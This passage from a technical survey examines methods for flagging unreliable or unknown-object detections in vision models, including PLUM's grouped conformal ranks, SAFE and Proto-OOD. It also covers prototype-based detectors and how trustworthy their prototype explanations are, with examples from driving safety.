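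Within a group, the raw score still varies with the area of the box, wh. PLUM uses a quarter of the images to fit the line s ≈ θ + η log(wh), then subtracts this line from the score. The reference detections come from the last quarter of the images. The final output is the conformal rank of the corrected score among the reference detections in the same group.

Suppose the line predicts a raw score of −1,800 for a traffic sign of a certain area, but its actual raw score is −2,100. Its corrected score is then −300. If 29 of the 999 references in its group have a corrected score of −300 or lower, the sign's rank is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.03. This is below an alarm level of 5%, so the sign is flagged.

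The procedure uses no unknown objects, needs no second run of the detector, and leaves the boxes, classes and confidence scores unchanged. However, it is weak for groups with few references. In the BDD100K test, the largest boxes had only 68 references away from the border and 97 at the border. An alarm level of 1% needs at least 99, so at that level PLUM cannot flag any box in these two groups. Large boxes often contain the nearest vehicles, so an engineer would want to collect more references for them.

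### Why one threshold for all boxes fails

Lee and colleagues explain the grouping with an artificial example in which half of the boxes are small and half are large. The distances of known objects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 10 for small boxes and on 0 for large ones. Unknown objects lie 2 farther out, around 12 for small boxes and 2 for large ones.

A single threshold that accepts 95% of the known objects is 11.28. It flags 10% of the known objects in small boxes and almost none in large boxes. It accepts 62% of all unknown objects, including almost every one in a large box, because a distance of about 2 is far below the threshold. With a separate threshold for each box size, the check flags 5% of the known objects in each group and accepts 36% of the unknown objects.

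Mixing box sizes lowers the AUROC in the same way. When a known and an unknown object are in boxes of the same size, the known one scores higher in 92% of pairs. When the sizes differ, the larger object almost always scores higher, so the known object scores higher in about 0% of pairs if it is the small one and about 100% if it is the large one. Each of the four size combinations makes up a quarter of the pairs, so the AUROC is about (92 + 92 + 0 + 100)/4 = 71. Ranking each box only among boxes of its own size removes the pairs of different sizes and gives an AUROC of 92.

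Mixed comparisons are common in real data too. On PASCAL-VOC, more than 83% of the pairs of one known and one unknown object come from different groups. The next table compares different pools of references using the same PLUM distance. AUROC and FPR95 are averages over unknown objects from MS-COCO and from OpenImages, another photo collection. The "false alarms" columns give the lowest and highest share of known objects flagged in any of the eight groups at an alarm level of 5%.

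| Reference pool | AUROC: VOC | AUROC: BDD100K | FPR95: VOC | FPR95: BDD100K | False alarms: VOC | False alarms: BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 74.2 | 94.4 | 80.2 | 38.8 | 0.05–20.1% | 0.0–36.6% |
| Same size level | 91.8 | 96.2 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 2.5–6.3% | 3.4–36.2% |
| Same size level and border contact | 91.8 | 95.9 | 41.1 | 22.0 | 0.8–7.4% | 2.6–5.3% |
| The same, with the area line (PLUM) | 93.0 | 96.3 | 36.7 | 19.1 | 0.8–7.5% | 2.6–5.8% |

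Size accounts for most of the gain in AUROC. Border contact does not raise AUROC and slightly lowers it on BDD100K, but a check that ignores border contact flags more than a third of the known objects in one group of driving detections. Objects at the border include road users just entering the camera's view, so a monitor with this fault would flag correct detections at a bad time.

PLUM hardly changes the total number of false alarms but spreads them more evenly across the groups. It keeps a small aeroplane that the single threshold rejects, but it rejects some large known objects that the single threshold accepts. Some groups are still harder than others. With unknown objects from MS-COCO, the AUROC on PASCAL-VOC for boxes away from the border is 84.8 at the smallest size level and at least 90.8 at the others.

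The references come from the detector's training images, so they may not be exchangeable with new detections. To check this, Lee and colleagues measured false alarms on validation images from the same collections. The worst group on PASCAL-VOC had a false-alarm rate of 7.5% at the 5% level. With its 362 references and 544 validation boxes, chance alone would put the rate between 2.4% and 8.1% in 95 of 100 cases. Across two detectors, two datasets and three alarm levels, none of the 93 results exceeded its expected range, and 23 fell below it. When PLUM misses its nominal rate, it thus tends to raise too few alarms on known objects. The validation images were recorded under conditions similar to those of the training images, so the check does not show whether this holds in snow or with a different camera.

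### Which layer to read

The choice of layer makes a large difference even when the distance and the grouping are fixed. The table gives the AUROC for Faster R-CNN, again averaged over both sets of unknown objects.

| Layer | VOC, one pool | VOC, by group | BDD100K, one pool | BDD100K, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| res2 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 53.5 | 89.6 |
| res3 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 51.8 | 92.3 |
| res4 | 63.5 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
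| res5 (used by PLUM) | 74.2 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| Feature pyramid | 53.9 | 82.3 | – | – |
| fc1 | 54.7 | 60.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| fc2 | 58.5 | 65.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| Logits | 78.0 | 76.9 | 86.8 | 84.1 |

Grouped ranks improve steadily along the backbone and get worse after it. With a single pool of references, the logits beat res5 by almost 4 points on PASCAL-VOC, which would lead to a different conclusion about the layers. Switching to res5 and grouping the references also add more together than the sum of their separate gains. Starting from fc2 with one pool, the switch adds 15.7 points and grouping adds 6.5, but doing both adds 34.5.

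Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with the task boundary, their term for the point where the layers built only for the known classes begin. In Faster R-CNN it lies just before the feature pyramid. A detector that has to distinguish horses from cows, dogs and cars can ignore stripes without increasing its training loss, since no known class looks like a striped horse. If the box head ignores stripes, a zebra and a horse end up with nearly the same feature, and no distance at that layer can separate them. Very early layers are also a poor choice, because they respond to local patterns such as edges and don't describe whole objects. The last backbone stage is the deepest layer before the boundary.

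Judging by the table, lost information seems to explain only part of fc2's low score. The logits are a linear function of fc2, so they cannot contain anything about the object that fc2 lacks. Yet on PASCAL-VOC they reach 76.9, against 65.0 for fc2. So fc2 must still contain useful evidence that the Mahalanobis distance uses poorly.

One reason is dilution, where a large deviation in one coordinate is lost in the sum over all of them. Suppose a feature has 1,000 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distances of known objects then average 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. An unknown object that deviates by 6 standard deviations in a single coordinate adds only 36 to its squared distance, which is too little to stand out from the normal variation. A score based on that coordinate alone would easily detect the object.

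Dilution may also reconcile PLUM's results, which favour earlier layers, with research on neural collapse, which seems to favour later ones. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, describe neural collapse as a state in which the features of each class shrink towards their class mean and the means spread as far apart as possible. It is strongest in the last layers. In an image classifier trained on 100 ImageNet classes, they found a correlation of 0.77 across layers between the degree of collapse and how well the layer could be used to recognise unknown images.

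Lee and colleagues point out that this result relies on a linear probe, a small classifier trained on each layer. A probe can learn which few directions matter, while the distance treats all directions alike after dividing by their variance. This explanation is plausible, but they compare layers using only distances, without a trained probe, so they do not test it directly.

Other researchers disagree about whether neural collapse helps to detect unknown inputs. In *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), a training loss that forces each class into a tighter cluster made unknown images harder to recognise, and a Mahalanobis distance on features from several scales worked better. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Haas and colleagues on scaling features to unit length as evidence that features close to collapse make unknown inputs harder to separate. Harun and colleagues cite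 work by Haas and colleagues on the same technique as evidence that collapse helps.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that, for image models not trained on the known classes, most architectures recognise unknown images best near the final layer, and any single intermediate layer brings marginal gains at best. This contradicts PLUM less than it seems to, because the last layers of such a model have not been trained to specialise in those classes. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) avoids choosing a single layer by storing unit-length class prototypes from several intermediate layers and comparing each with the new feature by cosine similarity. All of this work concerns whole images with one label.

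The backbone's advantage may also come from its pretraining. Detector backbones commonly start from weights trained on ImageNet, as in *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025). ImageNet's 1,000 classes include zebras and many other objects that count as unknown in detection tests, and the backbone may still encode the features that distinguish them. If so, its advantage would be smaller for objects that are also missing from ImageNet, such as unusual debris on a road. Testing a backbone trained from scratch could show whether pretraining explains the advantage.

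### How PLUM compares with other scores

The simplest competitor is the detector's own confidence, here the highest softmax probability of a known class. The energy score uses the same logits z₁ to z_K differently:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Low energy indicates a known object. Unlike the softmax, the energy depends on the overall size of the logits. Logits of (2, 0, 0) and (10, 8, 8) give the same highest softmax probability, 0.79, but energies of −2.2 and −10.2.

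VOS and SIREN both retrain the detector. VOS models the features of each class as a Gaussian, draws artificial outliers from its low-density edges and teaches the detector to separate them from known objects. SIREN shapes the detector's features to make unknown objects easier to recognise.

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) leaves the detector frozen but trains a small extra network on its features. It takes these features from four backbone layers that combine batch normalisation with a residual connection, a shortcut that carries activations past several layers. Residual connections help preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalisation rescales activations using averages and variances from the training data. These do not fit unfamiliar inputs, so such inputs can trigger unusually high activations. *SAFE* pools the features from each of the four layers inside the box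 and joins the results into one vector.

The extra network has to learn to recognise unusual vectors without any examples of unknown objects. Wilson and colleagues create substitutes by slightly altering every pixel of a training image in the direction that increases the detector's loss. Without using class prototypes, the network learns to distinguish the boxes in the original images from the same boxes in the altered ones, and gives each box a score between 0 and 1.

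The choice of layers also strongly affected the results in their experiments. With OpenImages as the unknown set for PASCAL-VOC, the four chosen layers gave an AUROC of 92.3, all 60 convolutional layers together gave 89.9, and four other layers picked at random gave 68.8. With MS-COCO, though, a set of twelve layers with residual connections did slightly better than the chosen four.

Lee and colleagues compared these scores on the benchmark that came with VOS. The table shows their results for a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, and the column headings name the known dataset and then the unknown one.

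| Score | VOC / COCO | VOC / OpenImages | BDD100K / COCO | BDD100K / OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 83.2 / 72.0 | 81.4 / 74.6 | 75.9 / 80.8 | 77.1 / 79.0 |
| Energy | 83.6 / 57.4 | 82.6 / 59.7 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 79.2 / 56.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance on fc2 | 58.0 / 96.9 | 55.4 / 97.6 | 88.1 / 57.0 | 87.1 / 59.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.7 / 60.3 | 82.0 / 60.8 | 90.1 / 42.5 | 90.8 / 39.4 |
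| SAFE | 78.6 / 51.1 | 90.7 / 24.0 | 92.0 / 23.9 | 95.3 / 14.0 |
| VOS (retrained) | 89.6 / 46.4 | 85.7 / 54.4 | 86.5 / 45.9 | 88.7 / 37.0 |
| SIREN (retrained) | 88.4 / 51.7 | 87.2 / 53.1 | – | – |
| PLUM | 91.5 / 44.2 | 94.5 / 29.3 | 95.1 / 24.4 | 97.5 / 13.9 |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every column, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. On FPR95, which measures the check at one practical setting, SAFE is ahead in two columns. Its 5-point lead on PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages is too large to be chance. On BDD100K, PLUM and SAFE differ by half a point or less. With 2,382 and 1,312 unknown detections, each figure has a standard error of about one point, so these differences could easily be chance.

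SAFE's figures also depend on who trained the extra network. With the same type of backbone, Wilson and colleagues report an FPR95 of 20.1% for PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages, which widens SAFE's lead, but 32.6% for BDD100K with MS-COCO, which puts it well behind. With a different backbone, RegNetX, they report 36.3% for PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, better than PLUM's 44.2%, though PLUM has no results with that backbone. SAFE's scores separate known from unknown images even on boxes that contain no object, so part of its success does not come from the objects.

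The table omits some strong competitors. Isaac-Medina and Breckon list FFS, which retrains the detector with artificial outliers, at an FPR95 of 44.15% and an AUROC of 89.7 for PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO. PLUM's FPR95 in the same pairing is 44.16%. The two results may not be directly comparable, because Isaac-Medina and Breckon's figures for VOS equal those that Wilson and colleagues give for the RegNetX backbone. The table also excludes methods that use large vision-language models while the detector runs. The absolute numbers for all scores contain an error, because about 13% of the objects detected in the benchmark's "unknown" images belong to known classes, as He, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*.

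Overall figures like these don't show how much a score's false alarm rate varies among groups of known objects. Lee and colleagues set one threshold per score so that 95% of the known detections on BDD100K passed, and looked at the group with the most false alarms among those with at least 200 known detections. The false alarm rate there was 46% for the detector's confidence, 24% for SAFE, 67% for VOS and 5.8% for PLUM. The grouped rank also works with scores other than the Mahalanobis distance, so an engineer who prefers SAFE could rank its output within the same groups and get the same limit on false alarms.

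### A detector without proposals

Lee and colleagues repeated the tests with Deformable DETR, a detector that uses a transformer to produce its boxes directly. Because this detector has no proposals, PLUM pools features from the last backbone stage inside the final output box. The task boundary now lies before the transformer, and grouped ranks again perform worse after it. On PASCAL-VOC, they give an AUROC of 92.9 at the backbone and 48.8 at the transformer's decoder, which is slightly worse than chance. On BDD100K, the values are 94.4 and 87.6.

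PLUM has the best AUROC and FPR95 in three of the four pairings. The exception is again PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages, where SAFE has an AUROC of 97.5 against PLUM's 95.1 and an FPR95 of 7.3% against 25.6%. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC falls below 60 on PASCAL-VOC, even with the best settings chosen for each unknown set.

On BDD100K, grouping made this detector's results worse. The average AUROC was 95.8 and the FPR95 was 24.6% with one pool of references, compared with 94.4 and 28.3% with PLUM. The supplement attributes the loss to border contact. Only 2.7% of the known detections touch the image border, compared with about a third of the unknown ones. A single pool gives boxes at the border lower ranks, whatever they contain, so its results improve from flagging unknown objects simply because they are at the border. Using border contact alone to separate known from unknown detections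 gives an AUROC of about 65.

PLUM's lower AUROC may not be a real loss on the road, because the extra AUROC comes from a difference between photo collections. The known images come from a camera in a car, while the unknown ones are ordinary photographs, in which large objects often extend beyond the frame. A deer in front of a car may not touch the image border. PLUM also narrows the range of false alarm rates across groups from 2.0–19.7% to 2.6–6.3%, which is probably worth more for a vehicle than the lost AUROC.

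### Activation boxes for detectors

Before PLUM, other work monitored detectors by checking whether their output stays within bounds seen in training. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) do this without features in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*. They summarise which labels occur in which regions of the training images over a short history, and filter out detections that do not fit the summary. A second check compares detections with the output of the object tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame.

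*BAM* (2024) applies the clustered activation boxes of Henzinger and colleagues to Faster R-CNN without retraining the detector. BAM's published results use its own detectors, so they cannot be compared with PLUM's.

BAM uses the fully connected layers of the box head, where PLUM's distance performs worst. These layers may still suit BAM, because an activation box responds to a single coordinate outside its range, so the other coordinates don't dilute the deviation. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, a deviation of 6 standard deviations in one coordinate would almost certainly fall outside the box.

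The same property makes the box sensitive to harmless deviations. If a box covers 10,000 training detections, a new object of a known class has about a 2 in 10,001 chance of falling outside it in any one coordinate. Over 1,000 independent coordinates, the chance of falling outside in at least one is about 18%. Real activations depend on one another, which lowers this figure, but a yes-or-no check can still raise many false alarms. Counting the coordinates outside the box, as Yahiaoui and colleagues do for classifiers, would reduce this sensitivity.

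*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains that activation boxes assume no particular distribution and enclose every training feature by construction, so the monitor never flags a training example. Engineers can combine such a box with formal verification. They prove that the later layers behave acceptably for every feature inside the box, and the monitor checks during operation that the feature is inside. The proof then covers each accepted detection individually, whereas a conformal rank limits only the average rate of false alarms. But the proof covers only the property that the engineers could state and prove. It cannot show that a detected pedestrian is real, because that does not depend on the later layers alone.

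## Detectors trained with prototypes, and explanations compared with prototypes

A detector's usual training doesn't force the features of pedestrians into one compact cluster, so the distance to their mean may be a poor guide to reliability. Engineers who can retrain the detector can add a compactness requirement to the loss. They can also make the detector classify objects by comparing their features with the prototypes, so that the match is part of the reason for the decision. Either way, they lose PLUM's advantage of leaving the detector unchanged.

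### Proto-OOD: pulling each class together

*Proto-OOD* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) builds on RT-DETR, a transformer detector that represents each possible object by one vector and predicts both the class and the box from it. A small added network converts this vector into a shorter one, the embedding r, and the prototypes are points in the embedding space.

The network changes throughout training, so a plain mean over all past embeddings would mix the output of many different versions of it. Chen and colleagues keep a running average instead. When an object of class c appears, they update the prototype p_c with its embedding r_c:

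p_c ← α p_c + (1 − α) r_c

With α = 0.99, for example, an embedding from 100 updates ago counts 37% as much as the newest one, and one from 500 updates ago counts less than 1%. Early embeddings contain little information about the class, so the averaging starts only after 40 passes through the training images for PASCAL-VOC and 25 for BDD100K.

A contrastive loss draws embeddings of the same class together and pushes other classes away. For object i, with all embeddings z scaled to length 1, it is

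loss_i = −log( Σ_same exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ_all exp(z_i · z_j / τ) )

The upper sum covers the other objects of the same class in the batch, the lower sum covers all other objects of any class, and τ is 0.2. Suppose a pedestrian's batch contains one other pedestrian and one cyclist, and its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the pedestrian and 0.5 with the cyclist. The loss is 0.20. If training lowers the similarity with the cyclist to 0, the loss falls to 0.02. However, one close neighbour of the same class is nearly enough for a low loss, so a class can stay split into several clusters, which a single prototype describes poorly.

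Like SAFE, Proto-OOD trains on substitutes for unknown objects, but Chen and colleagues make them in feature space. They measure the cosine w_j between an embedding r and each prototype p_j, and then add a weighted mixture of all prototypes to r:

r′ = r + Σ_j C_j p_j, with C_j = exp((1 − w_j)/2) / Σ_k exp((1 − w_k)/2)

The least similar classes get the largest weights, which moves r′ away from its own class, but the weights hardly differ. For example, if 20 classes have perpendicular prototypes of equal length and an embedding coincides with its own prototype, its own class gets a weight of 3.1% and every other class gets 5.1%. r′ then still has a cosine of 0.98 with its own prototype. In this idealised case, the substitutes lie just outside the class, so they can help the network learn a tight boundary but don't show it objects far from every class. Chen and colleagues criticise the altered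 images used by SAFE because their features are too uniform. Their own substitutes may have a similar weakness, since each one is an embedding plus nearly the same average.

The last component is the similarity module, a two-layer network that receives an embedding together with one prototype and outputs a number s. Training pushes s up for the matching class and down for background and for the substitutes. The module can learn which coordinates matter for the comparison, while cosine similarity has no such choice. The final score combines the two:

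E = exp(cos(r, p)) · s

E is not a probability, since its first factor alone ranges from 0.37 to 2.72. The published formula for s applies a ReLU just before the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Taken literally, the formula keeps s at 0.5 or above.

### Which detections count as known

In the usual benchmark, every detection on an image of known objects counts as a known object. In an example from Chen and colleagues, SAFE's detector labels a rail "boat", and the score is supposed to accept it. The threshold has to be more lenient to keep 95% of the detections on these images when they include such mistakes, so more unknown objects pass. Chen and colleagues propose a filter that keeps only the K most confident detections in each known image, where K is the number of annotated objects. The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC for PASCAL-VOC, with and without the filter.

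| Method | MS-COCO, unfiltered | MS-COCO, filtered | OpenImages, unfiltered | OpenImages, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 75.5 / 76.1 | 44.6 / 91.0 | 78.4 / 71.1 | 54.1 / 85.4 |
| VOS | 47.5 / 88.7 | 35.6 / 90.1 | 51.3 / 85.2 | 44.2 / 85.2 |
| SAFE | 47.4 / 80.3 | 44.7 / 82.4 | 20.1 / 92.3 | 23.0 / 92.6 |
| Proto-OOD | – | 31.0 / 90.2 | – | 33.3 / 89.7 |

When every method uses the same filter, Proto-OOD has the lowest FPR95 on MS-COCO, but SIREN has a slightly higher AUROC there and SAFE is clearly better on OpenImages. Chen and colleagues report more favourable main results for Proto-OOD because they compare its filtered figures with unfiltered figures for the other methods. For BDD100K, they give only this uneven comparison, in which Proto-OOD reaches an FPR95 of 19.8% with MS-COCO and 15.6% with OpenImages. The table may also contain a copying error, since the AUROC of VOS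 on OpenImages is 85.23 in both columns even though its FPR95 fell by 7 points.

The filter removes false detections, but it also removes known objects that the detector is unsure about, and these are often the hardest to separate from unknown ones. The test becomes a cleaner measure of novelty but less realistic, because on the road nobody knows K, and a reliability score ought to flag errors such as a rail labelled "boat". Chen and colleagues also object that the benchmark's 10,000 known images from BDD100K outweigh its 930 unknown ones from MS-COCO. This matters less than they suggest, because neither FPR95 nor AUROC depends on the ratio of known to unknown objects. A small unknown set only makes the figures noisier.

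It is also hard to tell how much of the result comes from the prototypes. Proto-OOD's detector, RT-DETR, is more accurate than the others, with a mean average precision (mAP) of 65.4 against 60.8 for SIREN and 48.9 for VOS. Without the contrastive loss and the substitutes, Proto-OOD already has an FPR95 of 35.6% on MS-COCO, the same as VOS. Adding the contrastive loss lowers it to 31.8%, and adding the substitutes as well lowers it to 31.0%. The reported spread for the full method is ±2.5 points, so the last drop could easily be chance.

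### Prototypes inside the decision

Proto-OOD still takes the class from an ordinary class layer and computes the match separately. Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, make the match the class score itself. They start from YOLOv8, which predicts classes and boxes at every position of three grids, with one position per 8, 16 or 32 pixels of the image. Each grid has its own prototype for every class and one for the background. The score of class k at a position with feature z is

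S_k = sigmoid(z · p_k + b_k)

where p_k is the prototype scaled to length 1 and b_k is a learned offset. An ordinary YOLOv8 also multiplies the feature by one weight vector per class, so most of the novelty lies in how training shapes these vectors.

One loss makes the prototypes of different classes perpendicular. It adds up |σ − 1| over the singular values σ of the matrix that contains all prototypes of a grid. The loss is zero exactly when the prototypes are perpendicular and have length 1, because all the singular values then equal 1. For example, two prototypes of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 between them have singular values of 1.34 and 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.89.

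Another loss ties the prototypes to places in the image. A grid position counts as "car" if its centre lies inside an annotated car, at least half a grid step from the edge. The loss penalises a weak response to the car prototype at these positions and a strong one elsewhere. For this loss, Xiang and colleagues use only the part of the car prototype that is perpendicular to all the others, ignoring features that cars share with buses. They train the finest grid only on objects up to 32 pixels wide and high, the middle one on objects up to 128 pixels, and the coarsest on objects of any size up to the height of the image.

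Accuracy, measured as mAP at an IoU of 0.5, rose on all four datasets. It went from 64.4 to 69.1 on photographs taken in low light, from 58.9 to 63.7 on photographs with artificial fog, and from 62.3 to 66.3 on ordinary photographs. On RTTS, a set of real hazy images with five classes of road users, it went from 74.4 to 76.0. The detector also became slightly faster, processing 137 images per second instead of 133.

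These gains need confirmation. Xiang and colleagues trained with a single random seed, and the RTTS test has only 433 images. They describe no separate validation images, so they may have chosen their settings on the test images. The parts of the method also interact unpredictably. On the low-light photographs, the loss that ties prototypes to places lowered mAP from 64.4 to 58.6 when used alone, yet the full method, which includes that loss, gave the best result.

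In this design, the prototype match is the confidence score, so it cannot serve as an independent check on that score for a single detection. The feature z also keeps its original length, so an unknown object can get a high score if its feature is long and points in roughly the same direction as a prototype. Xiang and colleagues did not test unknown objects.

PIEDet was designed to explain its decisions. Its responses to a class prototype at all positions form a map of where the evidence for that class lies, without extra passes through the network. On RTTS, the strongest point of the map lay inside the object in only 16% of cases. ODAM, which traces gradients back from one detection, reached 18%, and D-RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the detection changes, reached 37%. PIEDet draws one map for all cars in an image, so it cannot explain one car separately from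 the others. Using a shared map may also account for part of its low figure.

*ProtoP-OD* (Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues, 2024) inserts prototypes earlier, between the backbone and the transformer of a Deformable DETR. At every grid position, its "prototype neck" compares the image feature with 300 prototypes by dot product. A softmax turns the 300 results into shares that sum to 1. A further layer converts these shares into the vector that goes to the transformer, so the transformer receives information about the image only through the shares.

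Here a prototype stands for a part of an object or a piece of its surroundings. Before training, Rath-Manakidis and colleagues assign every prototype to a class. An alignment loss then rewards prototypes of the right class near each annotated object:

loss = −log(0.001 + a)

The quantity a is the combined share of the right class's prototypes around the object, with positions weighted by a bell curve that peaks at the centre of the box. The loss is 0.51 when a is 0.6 and 0.10 when a is 0.9. In one photograph of children, separate prototypes respond to heads, to bodies and to the space between people. The bell curve extends beyond the outline of the object, so training also rewards "person" prototypes for responding to nearby background such as this space.

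The neck lowers the detector's accuracy, most of all in the versions that are easiest to interpret. The table shows mAP on MS-COCO, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, sets small shares to exactly zero, and argmax keeps only the strongest prototype.

| Version | mAP | Active prototypes per position |
|---|---|---|
| No neck | 40.0 | – |
| Softmax, no alignment loss | 38.3 | 300 |
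| Softmax | 38.0 | 300 |
| Sparsemax | 36.7 | 8.5 |
| Argmax | 33.3 | 1 |

With argmax, a coloured map of the strongest prototypes contains everything the transformer receives from the backbone, but the detector scores almost 7 points lower. Softmax lowers the score by only 2 points, but a map of the few strongest prototypes then leaves out information that the transformer uses. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues also found that the detector can confuse rare classes with common ones that often appear beside them, because it represents the rare object with the common class's prototypes.

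PIEDet probably avoids such a loss of accuracy because its prototypes affect only the class branch, and it still predicts boxes from the full features. A narrow neck could also make unknown objects harder to recognise. Lee and colleagues argue that layers built for the known classes discard the information that sets unknown objects apart. If they are right, sorting the whole image into class-aligned prototypes would discard that information earlier. Rath-Manakidis and colleagues did not test this.

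### When a displayed prototype misleads

A prototype can be shown as a picture, usually the training image whose feature lies closest to it. The picture suggests that the detector chose "horse" because the object looks like this horse. The main objection to this explanation is that two images can be close in feature space without looking alike to a person, since a network maps many different images to nearly the same feature. A zebra may match a horse because of its legs or the grass around it, and the picture of the horse does not show which.

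In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) criticized ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares patches of an image with learned prototype patches. They found that deliberately crafted changes to an image, and even JPEG compression artifacts, can produce matches that make no sense to a person.

Mismatches also occur without any tampering. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues examined two ProtoPNets, one trained on bird species and the other on 30 everyday classes. A prototype showing a rusty blackbird's neck matched eyes, beaks and necks in test images, and one showing a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. After they rotated a photograph of a western grebe by 25 degrees, one of its three nearest prototypes was a piece of background from another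 class. Part of the problem is that ProtoPNet shows the location of a match by enlarging a coarse grid of similarities to the size of the image and marking the patch with the highest similarity, although each grid position depends on a much wider area.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues then showed 15 people prototypes from ten everyday classes and asked them to guess the class. Participants were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% of the time with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree and shares them between classes. They rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as fully useful for identifying the class. ProtoPNet's high score is weak evidence that its prototypes explain anything, because a patch cut from a photograph of a snowmobile shows part of a snowmobile whatever the network compared. The study was also small, and it did not test whether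 seeing a prototype helps people notice a wrong decision, which a safety engineer would want to know.

One reply to the objection is to show more accurately which parts of the image match the prototype. Gautam and colleagues developed a method that traces the similarity back through the network to individual pixels. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tried it, it marked the edges of the grebe's upper body more precisely than ProtoPNet had. But for a red-breasted merganser, it marked the beak although the prototype showed the back of the head.

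Rath-Manakidis and colleagues argue instead that their maps are faithful because the transformer receives only the prototype shares. This is a good reason to believe that the prototypes affect the decision, but a person still has to guess from examples what each prototype stands for.

The distance to a prototype can separate known from unknown objects even if nobody can interpret it, so a misleading picture does not necessarily make the score useless. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested this by training a ProtoPNet on 150 bird species and using the distance to the nearest prototype as the score. The score separated these species well from photographs of house numbers (AUROC 95.8) but much less well from 50 other bird species (AUROC 69.1), so training with prototypes did not make closely related unknown classes easy to recognise.

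### Body parts as prototypes

A more direct way to avoid guessing what each prototype means is to decide it in advance. Feifel's doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, defended in December 2025, does this with body parts. His detector takes a single camera image and computes a feature at every grid position. Training pulls the features of each body part towards a vector for that part and pushes other features away. The detector recognises a part when the squared Euclidean distance between a feature and the part's vector is small. Background has no vector, so its features only have to lie far from all the body-part vectors.

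Feifel had earlier built a version with unlabelled prototypes of pedestrians, which doesn't specify what each prototype represents. When the parts are labelled, people decide beforehand what a match with the "head" vector means. Labelled parts can also give more information than a box when a parked car hides half of a pedestrian, because they show which parts the detector found.

Labelling body parts in real photographs is expensive, so Feifel trained on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones. He reports that the detector adapted to real scenes and performed as well as the best existing pedestrian detectors. He attributes this transfer to the structured feature space, since a useful description of a hand should fit a computer-generated hand as well as a real one.

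The detector forms part of a safety argument. Feifel describes accidents as happening when a triggering condition exposes a hidden weakness in the network, causing a detection error that makes the vehicle act wrongly. In his example, scattered black and white pixels cause a leading detector to miss a pedestrian directly in front of the car. He considers three weaknesses: people cannot understand why the network produces its outputs, it generalises poorly to new scenes, and small disturbances disrupt it. He argues that engineers should reduce these weaknesses by design and then use measurements to show that they have done so.

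He proposes two groups of measurements. Detection metrics weight errors by their importance for driving, so missing a pedestrian who is crossing in front of the car counts more than missing a person on a distant bench. Assurance metrics measure properties such as how tightly the features of a body part cluster and how far apart different parts lie. Ordinary softmax training guarantees neither tight clusters nor wide separation, so two features of the same class can lie further apart than features of different classes.

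Feifel also borrows an idea from DO-178C, an aviation software standard under which engineers break a program into pieces and trace each piece to a requirement. A network's millions of weights do not divide up this way, so his design separates the feature extraction, the prototypes and the layer that measures similarity, and gives each its own requirement. For example, the feature space must have an explicit structure.

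A requirement of this kind is easy to test, but it is less certain that meeting it makes the detector safer. Tight, well-separated clusters show that the network distinguishes heads from legs in the test images. Detection metrics are needed to show whether it misses fewer pedestrians as a result, and Feifel limits the evidence to the environment that the engineers have defined. Named parts also do not help distinguish a real person from one printed on a bus, because both have a head and arms.

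### Comparing the reasons for a decision

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method developed for image classifiers that leaves the network unchanged. PCX measures how much each channel (one coordinate of a layer's output) contributed to the predicted class. It compares these contributions instead of features because a channel can be strongly active without affecting the result.

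It does this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and distributes it backwards through the network. If neuron i sends the amount z_ij to neuron j, and j has relevance R_j, then i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

A small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose three neurons send 6, 3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 4. The total is 8, so they receive relevances of 3, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 4. Summing each channel's relevance over all image positions gives the concept relevance vector ν of the prediction, with one number per channel. Dreyer and colleagues show what a channel responds to by displaying the training images in which it contributed most.

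They then collect the vectors of all training images of a class and fit a Gaussian mixture to them:

p_k(ν) = Σ_i λ_i N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i)

Each Gaussian N has its own mean μ_i, covariance Σ_i and share λ_i of the class. Its mean is a prototype, here a typical pattern of reasons for choosing the class. The score of a new prediction is log p_k(ν), and a low value means the network made the prediction in an unusual way. The difference ν − μ_i shows which concepts contributed more or less than usual. In one example, a photograph labelled "flamingo" is slightly unusual because water contributed more, and red plumage less, than in the prototype.

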